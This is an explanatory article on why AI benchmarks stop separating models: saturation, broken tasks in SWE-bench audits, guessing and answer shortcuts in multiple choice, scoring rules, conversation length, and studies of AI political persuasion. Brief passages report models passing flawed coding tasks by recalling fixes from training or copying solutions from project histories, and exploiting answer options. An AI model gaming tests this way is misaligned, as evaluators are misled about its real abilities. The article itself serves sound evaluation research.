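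They then looked for features that might delay saturation. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included age, size, popularity and several design features, age and size had the most consistent effects. Larger and newer benchmarks were less saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from the index itself, because its formula includes n.

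Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks in their sample were private. Four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6 percent of the time, so the comparison could hardly have detected a benefit from secrecy, even if none of the private ones had been saturated.

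The evidence for expert curation is somewhat better. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the reasoning tests ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. However, crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, so age may still explain part of the difference. Multilingual benchmarks were also less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains most of that gap.

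### Ceilings below 100 percent

The highest attainable score on a benchmark can be well below 100 percent. If correct work fails on a share f of the benchmark's items, a model that does every task properly scores 1 − f. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling. When scores level off near it because of these faulty items, the plateau can be mistaken for a limit of the models.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version for unfair tests and vague descriptions. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

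OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, but o3 solved them reliably, so at least some fixes evidently pass their tests.

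About 35 percent of the audited problems had tests so narrow that they rejected working solutions over details of how they were written. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Another 19 percent had tests that were too wide and checked for features the description didn't mention. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three faults, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

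A model can still pass a flawed problem if its training data included the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. The benchmark can therefore still separate models near its noise ceiling, but the differences partly reflect how much of the benchmark each model saw in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

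OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In separate reviews of those tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken.

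The best model had already scored ten points above the noise ceiling of about 70 percent that would apply if broken tasks were impossible to pass. At least 56 of its passes must therefore have come from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 105 by the engineers'. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes, the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Models can also guess an unstated requirement or find the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The 70 percent figure is best read as the share of tasks on which a pass or a failure is meaningful.

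Impossible tasks also shrink the gaps between models. Suppose two models solve 95 and 98 percent of the sound tasks. If 30 percent of the benchmark is impossible, their overall scores are 66.5 and 68.6 percent, and the gap falls from 3 points to 2.1. By the earlier sample-size rule, evaluators would then need about 10,400 tasks per model instead of about 780. If both models attempt the same tasks, evaluators need only about 1.4 times as many as with a sound benchmark, because both models fail the impossible tasks and those results cancel out. Tasks that a model can pass through memory or luck do more damage because they don't cancel out.

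### When nearly every model fails

A test with written answers can be too hard to separate weak models, just as it can be too easy to separate strong ones, because scores bunch near zero instead of near 100 percent. Multiple-choice tests that are too hard separate models even less well because models can guess. For example, two models one step apart in ability might know the answers to 0.7 and 1.8 percent of the questions. If they score nothing on the rest, about 2,000 questions per model are enough to tell them apart. If they guess the rest from four options, they score about 25.5 and 26.3 percent, and the luck in guessing raises the number of questions needed to about 56,000 per model.

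Benchmark makers often accept very low scores at first so that a test will stay useful longer. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and its makers kept only questions that the language models of the time could not reliably answer. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set.

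*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) covers 29 models' answers to the exam's 513 multiple-choice questions without images. Mean accuracy was 17 percent, which is what random guessing would give if every question had six options, though the actual number ranges from 2 to 21. On 85 of the questions, no model gave the correct answer, so those questions could not separate any of the 29 models.

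Even so, the test distinguished between the models as a group. When the researchers split the questions in half and compared the models' results on the two halves, the reliability was 0.96. A low average score is therefore not enough to show a floor effect, because a hard test can still distinguish between models if some of its questions are of suitable difficulty for them.

The fitted item response curves gave the most information at an ability of −0.35, close to where most of the models were. Information dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. Sharma and colleagues warn that the exam may therefore separate leading models poorly. That would be odd for such a hard exam, and the finding is open to doubt. The analysis excluded the 85 unsolved questions, which may be the ones that separate stronger models. The pool of models was also small. The researchers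 capped extreme discrimination estimates for between 14 and 26 percent of the questions, and the information peak moved when they restarted the fitting from different random values.

Leading models now score well above the floor. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent on the whole exam with tools, a result that isn't directly comparable with the 17 percent. The exam's makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it. Within two years, the best models have gone from failing nearly every question to solving most of them, and a ceiling is now the more pressing concern. How soon they reach it depends partly on how many of the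 remaining questions have wrong answers in the key.

### Finding differences in solved tasks

Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive, and checking them takes skilled people. Evaluators can instead look at how models solve the tasks they all get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether transcripts of correct solutions still reveal which models are more capable. A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a task, including its visible reasoning, messages and tool use.

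The researchers recreated saturation from past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. The main test covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. In each field, the researchers counted an item as saturated if the three strongest older models had all solved it. They applied item response theory to the remaining, harder items to measure every model's true ability. The prediction methods were given only correct transcripts from up to 100 saturated items per field, so they had no access to the new models' results on the harder items.

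With correctness removed, benchmark scores say nothing about how the new models differ. The baseline therefore gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The researchers compared it with four methods of reading the transcripts:

| Method | How it works | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Assigns the older models' average ability | 1.37 |
| Single ratings | A language model rates each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
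| Text embeddings | Software turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content | 1.01 |
| Simple features | Software counts length, tool calls, hedging words and similar properties | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | A language model compares two transcripts and picks the more capable model | 0.26 |

In pairwise judging, the judge was one of the three strongest older models. It saw each pair of transcripts in both orders, so that a preference for whichever came first would cancel out. The researchers first had it compare older models with each other, whose abilities they knew, to learn how strongly its preferences tracked real differences. If the judge prefers one model in w of n comparisons, the estimated difference in ability is

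ln[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)] / k

where k is the judge's sensitivity on that benchmark. Suppose the judge prefers a new model to an older one in 30 of 40 comparisons, and k is 0.8. The logarithm is 1.04, so the new model is about 1.3 units more capable. The final prediction is a weighted average over all the older models and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where the judge was more consistent.

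Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. None of the other three methods reliably beat the baseline once the researchers accounted for the uncertainty of the predictions. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A forecaster who expected progress to continue would probably beat it too.

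An error of 0.5 is small enough to detect a new generation of models but often too large to rank the models within it. In science, the abilities of the eight models from early 2026 ranged only from 1.22 to 1.76, so the typical error was nearly as large as the range. In coding, the range was about 1.05 and the typical error was 0.33, small enough to tell the strongest model from the weakest. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics. A separate analysis in the same study, which allowed the benefit to vary by field, estimated that squared error fell overall by a factor of about 2.4, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 5.

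Much of the useful evidence was in the models' reasoning. Hiding it roughly tripled or quadrupled the squared error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because many developers don't publish their models' full reasoning. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

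One physics question shows how comparing transcripts can both help and mislead. Both models chose the right answer, but gpt-oss-20b mostly recalled a standard result, while the much stronger glm-5.2 derived it. When the judge rated the transcripts separately, it gave each 6 out of 10. When it compared them, it preferred glm-5.2's transcript, whichever came first, because of the derivation. But it hadn't checked the derivation and missed an algebraic slip in it.

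Such habits can make a judge err repeatedly in the same direction, and extra transcripts don't correct that. In mathematics in early 2026, predictions got worse as the researchers added more items. From early 2024 to early 2026, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests in science and mathematics.

The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for the three new models without this ability but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the judge placed them 2.1 to 3.0 units below their true ability. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. Simple features did far worse, with an average squared error of 578 across all eight models, probably because the reasoning models' transcripts were unlike anything in the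 older group. A safety team that relied on either method would have made its largest errors just when capabilities jumped, and with pairwise judging it would have mistaken the reasoning models for much weaker ones.

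## Answer formats that hide what a model can do

A test with tasks of suitable difficulty can still fail to separate models because of the answers it allows or how it scores them. In multiple choice, a model can pick the right option without knowing the answer. A scoring rule can give the same mark to answers of very different quality.

### What guessing costs

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If each guess succeeds with probability c, the model's expected score is

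observed score = c + (1 − c)p

With four options, c is 0.25, so two models that know 40 and 60 percent of the answers score 55 and 70 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15 because the weaker model guesses on more questions. The table applies the earlier sample-size rule to these two models.

| Answer format | Expected scores | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 40% and 60% | about 126 |
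| Ten options | 46% and 64% | about 155 |
| Four options | 55% and 70% | about 214 |
| Two options | 70% and 80% | about 390 |

Evaluators can correct for guessing by solving the formula for p, which gives (observed score − c)/(1 − c). This restores the 20-point gap but increases the random error by the same factor, so the comparison needs as many questions as it did without the correction. Formats with few options are common. About 35 percent of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have only two possible answers, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*.

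The three-parameter version of item response theory adds guessing to the item's curve:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, a is the item's discrimination and b its difficulty. The new parameter, c, is the success rate of a model with very low ability. Let K be the chance of success without guessing, as in the two-parameter version. The item's information is then

I = a²K(1 − K) × (1 − c)K / P

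The first part is the information without guessing. The second part is the share of the model's correct answers that come from knowledge. This share is smallest for weak models, so guessing removes the largest proportion of the information about them. A four-option item keeps 73 percent of its information about a model with a 90 percent chance of knowing the answer, 60 percent if that chance is 50 percent, and 23 percent if it is 10 percent.

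Sharma and colleagues analyzed Humanity's Last Exam with the two-parameter version, which does not account for guessing, although all the questions were multiple choice. Accounting for guessing would probably have lowered the information most at low abilities and moved its peak toward higher abilities. This is another reason to doubt their finding that the exam measures the strongest models poorly.

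### Choosing an answer without the question

Models can often do better than blind guessing by using clues in the options. One science question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options. It correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

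In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25 percent, and 41 percent on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10 percent. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, it scored 83 percent.

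If every model could use such shortcuts equally well, they would have the same effect as a higher guessing rate. With c at 0.41, telling apart the two models in the table would take about 310 questions each, twice as many as with ten options and blind guessing. This is close to a worst case, because a model that sees the question may not use the shortcuts.

Shortcuts that only some models find are a different problem, since they create gaps unrelated to the subject of the test. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal questions that one model could answer from the options alone. Ten of twelve other models then gained at most 1.5 points from the options, but the remaining two gained much more. Options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question, gave no such advantage.

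A model can sometimes use real knowledge to choose the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 56 percent on ARC. The researchers then read the written reasoning of three models and found that these models often tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, their reconstructions matched the original in 83 percent of the cases where the model chose correctly and 9 percent of those where it didn't. The knowledge this takes may not be what the test's designers wanted to measure.

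A model's habits in choosing answers can also distort comparisons. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items. They estimated how much each model was helped or hurt by its tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers, such as "Yes" or "No". Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers, but removing this effect moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

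### The same questions with free answers

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored at least 30 points higher when they could reason about the options. Blind guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, so it can't explain the whole gain. Picking the option closest to an answer the model had already worked out explained only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options but failed without them. Strict grading may explain some of the rest, because a program checked the answers given without options and accepted only matching numbers or formulas.

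Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90 percent when given answer options, so the format left little room for their scores to differ. The advantage of the larger reasoning models appeared mainly when they answered without options.

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro that still made sense without their answer options. They used answer matching, in which a language model checks whether a model's written answer means the same as the reference answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 percent compared with multiple choice, and the best model scored only 60 percent. The rankings also changed. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably, while models tuned for conversation, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to rise. Some of these changes were statistically significant, but the GPQA comparison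 used only about 126 questions, so small changes in rank there mean little.

A large drop in scores can also leave the ranking unchanged. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers 850 pairs of answers from six models to questions about one day's news. Accuracy was 86.9 percent with answer options and 70 to 71 percent without, depending on which model graded the free answers. The six models ranked in the same order in both formats with every grader.

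Even when multiple choice ranks models in the same order as free answers, it may need many more questions to reveal that order. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a copy that had half its parameters removed, a way of making models cheaper to run. Across nine languages, the removal lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 percent on free answers, but only from 90.0 to 86.8 percent on multiple choice. By the sample-size rule, detecting the gap takes about 610 questions per model with free answers and about 2,100 with multiple choice.

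The damaged model often still recognized an answer that it no longer produced. Of the Swahili questions that the intact model answered correctly in both formats, the damaged model could answer 39 percent only when given options. Wen and colleagues reversed much of this loss by putting one worked example in the prompt, which shrank the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Free answers therefore better show what users will get from the damaged model, but they make the loss of knowledge look larger than it was.

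Multiple-choice options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of audio models, all five models answered one question correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option in the multiple-choice version. Across the whole test, models chose a wrong option but clearly passed on the free answer in 6 percent of cases. More often, in 19 percent of cases, they chose the right option but clearly failed on the free answer.

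### Scoring rules that discard information

Some scoring rules hide differences between models even when answers are free-form. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰. The table compares pass-or-fail scoring with giving credit for each step.

| Accuracy per step | Tasks passed | Tasks per model, pass or fail | Tasks per model, each step scored |
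|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.1% and 0.6% | about 2,850 | about 51 |
| 80% and 90% | 10.7% and 34.9% | about 58 | about 26 |
| 95% and 99% | 59.9% and 90.4% | about 37 | about 38 |

Pass-or-fail scoring shrinks a ten-point difference in per-step accuracy to half a point in the first row, but expands a four-point difference to more than 30 points in the last. Crediting each step wouldn't help in the last row, because a failed task there usually contains only one error, so you can already learn nearly everything about how the model did from the fail alone. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore separates models well when they rarely make mistakes and very badly when they often do.

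Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly, because models may correct their mistakes and their accuracy may change along the way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models did not have this problem.

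Coarse rating scales lose information in a similar way. Suppose the quality of two models' answers follows bell curves with the same spread and slightly different averages. Telling the two models apart with pass-or-fail marks takes about 1.6 times as many answers as with exact quality scores if the pass mark is at the average, 2.3 times as many if it is one standard deviation away, and 7.6 times as many if it is two standard deviations away. A five-point scale with well-placed levels requires only about 9 percent more answers than exact scores, but it is no better than pass or fail if raters use just two of the levels.

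Partly correct answers are common. In the *LongAudioSpan* test, about 39 percent of free-form answers scored between 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of 0.8, all of them would have been scored the same as completely wrong answers.

Multiple-choice accuracy also discards how strongly a model favored the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of fairly small models and treating training computation as a rough stand-in for capability. On ARC Challenge, the log probability a model assigned to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation on about 90 percent of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other listed options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that strong.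 Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

### The debate over sudden abilities

Scoring rules were central to a debate in 2022 and 2023 about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

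Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps in performance come from the metric. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of getting all L digits of an answer right is about p^L, which stays near zero until p is fairly high. They rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting wrong tokens (small pieces of text) instead of requiring an exact match, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

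*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may be only one token away but is off by 7,000. It also describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that jumps on two knowledge benchmarks persisted when they scored models by the probabilities of their answers. The survey concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Still, two models that both score near zero under exact match may differ considerably in how close they come to the right answer.

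### Keeping the advantages of constrained formats

Multiple choice is popular because a program can grade it instantly, and everyone who grades the same answers gets the same score. Free answers often need a person or another model to judge them. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, changing the grading model shifted scores for the same answers by up to 14.7 points.

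Adding options to a multiple-choice question reduces lucky guesses, but poorly written options can create new shortcuts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this made the right ones easier to spot. They trained a model to answer without seeing the questions, and after correction for guessing, it scored 34 percent on MMLU-Pro and 19 percent on MMLU. But Raman and colleagues, who prompted models without training them for this task, found that most had more trouble exploiting shortcuts in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU.

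*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to add options without writing new ones. Several questions about the same passage share one list of all their options, and the model must match each question with its answer. Five four-option questions produce a list of 20 options, most of them plausible for at least one question. On the reading test QuALITY, the best of 11 models fell from 95.5 to 92.3 percent, and the worst from 70.4 to 46.7 percent. The weak models had apparently gained much more from ruling out wrong options in the original format.

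Pooling nearly doubled the gap between the best and worst models but did little to separate the top two. Their scores fell from 95.5 and 91.6 percent to 92.3 and 87.3 percent, so telling them apart still takes about 760 questions per model, down from about 830.

Pooling can also show how often models choose an answer when none is correct, which ordinary multiple choice can't measure because it always includes a correct option. Eltahir and colleagues removed the right answers to two of the five questions in each group and allowed models to answer "none". Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the remaining questions, at 75.0 and 75.3 percent. But Gemini 3.6 Flash chose an option for 28 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 70 percent for Flash-Lite.

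Another fix is to make models reason before they see the options. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice then remained a good proxy for free answers, as long as the model had to choose an option without further reasoning. Evaluators can't stop most reasoning models from thinking again once the options appear.

Free answers remove the options, and grading them has become much easier. Chandak and colleagues tested how well several grading methods agreed with a program that could check answers to mathematics problems. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Answer matching, in which a language model compares a free answer with a reference answer, scored 0.97 even when the matching model had only 1.7 billion parameters, while multiple choice scored 0.26. Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice overall, because models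 wrote longer responses when they were given options. The researchers did not test whether a model could gain undeserved credit from the matcher, for example by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

However, many existing questions don't work without their options. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. In the earlier example with models that know 40 and 60 percent of the answers, switching from four options to free answers reduces the number of questions needed by about 41 percent. If the switch also eliminates more than half of the questions, the smaller test will separate those two models less reliably than the original did. Converting a benchmark therefore makes it better at separating models only if the options hid more of the difference between them than blind guessing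 alone would, or if evaluators write new questions to replace the lost ones.

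## Interactions and tasks that are too short

An evaluation format can have well-chosen questions and allow free-form answers but still be too short to show how models differ. Almost every current model can return a greeting or carry out a simple request. Failures such as forgetting what a user said, contradicting an earlier answer or losing track of a plan can only appear in a longer conversation or task.

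### What extra turns add

Suppose a weak model makes an obvious mistake in 2 percent of its replies and a strong model in 0.5 percent, with the same risk at every turn. The evaluators record only whether each conversation contains a mistake. The earlier sample-size rule then gives these figures:

| Replies per conversation | Conversations with a mistake | Conversations per model | Total replies per model |
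|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% and 0.5% | about 1,150 | about 1,150 |
| 6 | 11.4% and 3.0% | about 190 | about 1,150 |
| 50 | 63.6% and 22.2% | about 25 | about 1,250 |
| 500 | nearly 100% and 91.8% | about 120 | about 60,000 |

Lengthening conversations from 1 reply to 50 greatly reduces the number of conversations needed, but hardly changes the total number of replies. At 500 replies, nearly every conversation contains a mistake, so a ceiling effect again hides the difference between models. If mistakes occur at random, then, evaluators can tell models apart almost as well with many short exchanges as with a few long ones.

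Collecting more one-turn conversations doesn't help when a mistake depends on what came before. A model that never receives a second message has no opportunity to forget the first, so a one-turn format cannot distinguish models that make such mistakes from models that don't. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues exposed a failure of this kind, which reasoning models avoided.

Very long conversations aren't always the right target, though. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that conversations between people in existing collections averaged 9.3 turns, and few were longer than 20. In their own study, raters read a conversation up to some point and judged a model's next reply. Raters in a pilot struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable.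 Two models that both reply sensibly therefore get the same mark, even if one would go wrong ten turns later.

### Votes on replies and votes on conversations

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways for people to rate chatbots. The chatbots are now very old, but few studies have tested rating methods against each other so directly. Paid online workers each played a character described in two sentences. Every chat opened with "Hi!" and ended after the worker and the chatbot had each sent six messages.

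In the turn-by-turn vote, the worker saw two replies at every turn, one from each model, and picked the better one. The chat then continued from that reply. In the whole-conversation vote, people read two finished conversations and chose between the speakers. A variant used conversations that each model had held with itself. In the last two methods, which involved one model at a time, workers marked each reply as it came, then rated the whole chat from 1 to 5.

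Smith and colleagues compared the main model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, with a 90-million-parameter model trained on the same data, a copy of the main model that was allowed to give very short replies, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit posts but not fine-tuned on dialogue. The table shows how often the main model won. Each range covers three questions: which model people preferred, which sounded more human, and which was more interesting.

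| Method | Against the 90-million model | Against the copy with short replies | Against the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn vote, all turns | 48–51% | 63–68% | 71–81% |
| Turn-by-turn vote, majority of turns 2–6 | 49–55% | 74–84% | 85–93% |
| Whole-conversation vote | 56–61% | 77–85% | 54–70% |
| Whole-conversation vote, models talking to themselves | 55–57% | 73–83% | 61–66% |
| One model at a time, replies (majority of turns 3–6) | 52–59% | 52–60% | 60–64% |
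| One model at a time, final rating | 60–66% | 58–65% | 70–73% |

Workers had no clear preference between two models that differed thirtyfold in size when votes from all turns were combined, partly because the larger model did badly on the greeting. It won 52 to 56 percent of the votes on turns 2 to 6, so it must have won only about 30 percent on the first turn. Smith and colleagues suggest that it lost those first-turn votes because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the small model did. An evaluation that stopped after one reply would have ranked the small model higher, the reverse of the ranking on later turns.

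The whole-conversation methods did better on this pair, possibly because both models in the turn-by-turn vote answer from a shared history. A model that tends to wander off the subject is brought back to it each time the worker picks the other model's reply, so its faults can't build up.

The turn-by-turn vote was by far the most sensitive method for comparing the main model with the untuned one. The main model won 93 percent of conversations on preference, compared with 70 percent when people read finished conversations. The untuned model's replies often made little sense in context, which Smith and colleagues think is obvious to someone in the middle of a chat but easier to miss when reading it afterwards. The 93 percent comes from dropping the first turn and giving each conversation to the model that won more of the remaining turns. Simply counting all the votes gives 80 percent. Majority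 counting gives a higher percentage, but it also turns five votes into one, so the evidence isn't necessarily stronger.

No method was best for all three pairs. The researchers suggest whole-conversation ratings for subtle differences and turn-by-turn votes for obvious ones, but acknowledge that three pairs are too few to establish such a rule. The result for the small model is also less certain than it looks, because the turn-by-turn comparisons averaged 231 votes, which gives a margin of error of at least 6 points either way. A vote of 48 to 51 percent therefore does not rule out a true win rate in the mid-50s. Every chat had six turns, so the experiment compared ways of judging short conversations and didn't test whether longer ones would have helped.

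### Persuasion by message and by conversation

Two large studies of political persuasion allow a rough comparison between a one-shot format and an interactive one. In the first, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 24 language models wrote 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues. The study recruited 25,982 US adults and measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between people who read a message and people who read none.

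A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in parameter count added about 2.9 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most capable models, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

The researchers call these sharply diminishing returns. This is partly an effect of the plot's scale, since a fixed gain for every tenfold increase in parameters always appears to level off when plotted against the raw number of parameters. However, their best-fitting curve also flattened on a logarithmic scale, and it predicted that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. The evidence for this extra flattening was modest, since the curve's average prediction error was 1.40, compared with 1.47 for a straight line.

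The format may have limited the best models. A short message has to be coherent, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side. Leading models already had the maximum score on a measure of these basics. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for that measure, the link between model size and persuasiveness shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. This would fit a ceiling effect, in which every competent model writes an adequate message and the format leaves no room to do better.

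If single messages are too short to separate the models, conversations should separate them better, because a model can answer objections and tailor its next argument to the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the benefit of interaction may depend on how researchers set it up.

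The conversations were more persuasive, but they don't seem to have spread the models further apart. Persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.9 points for single messages, which is for a tenfold increase in model size. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. If developers make a model ten times larger and train it on the same amount of text, computation grows tenfold and the expected gain in conversations is 1.6 points. If they also use ten times as much text, computation grows a hundredfold and the expected gain is 3.2 points. The 2.9 points for single messages falls between these two gains. The two studies used different countries, issues and models, which could hide a small effect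 of format, but there is no sign that persuasion rose much faster with model size in conversations.

Another explanation is that persuasiveness itself rises slowly with model size, and both formats measured it correctly. The conversation study supports this well, because its format detected other differences. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, were 3.5 points apart, more than twice the predicted gain from ten times as much computation. The only known difference between them was their post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from general text. Telling a model to pack its arguments with information also raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, so people's opinions evidently had room to move further. According to Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, the amount of information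 the models supplied explained about half of the variation in persuasion across models and methods.

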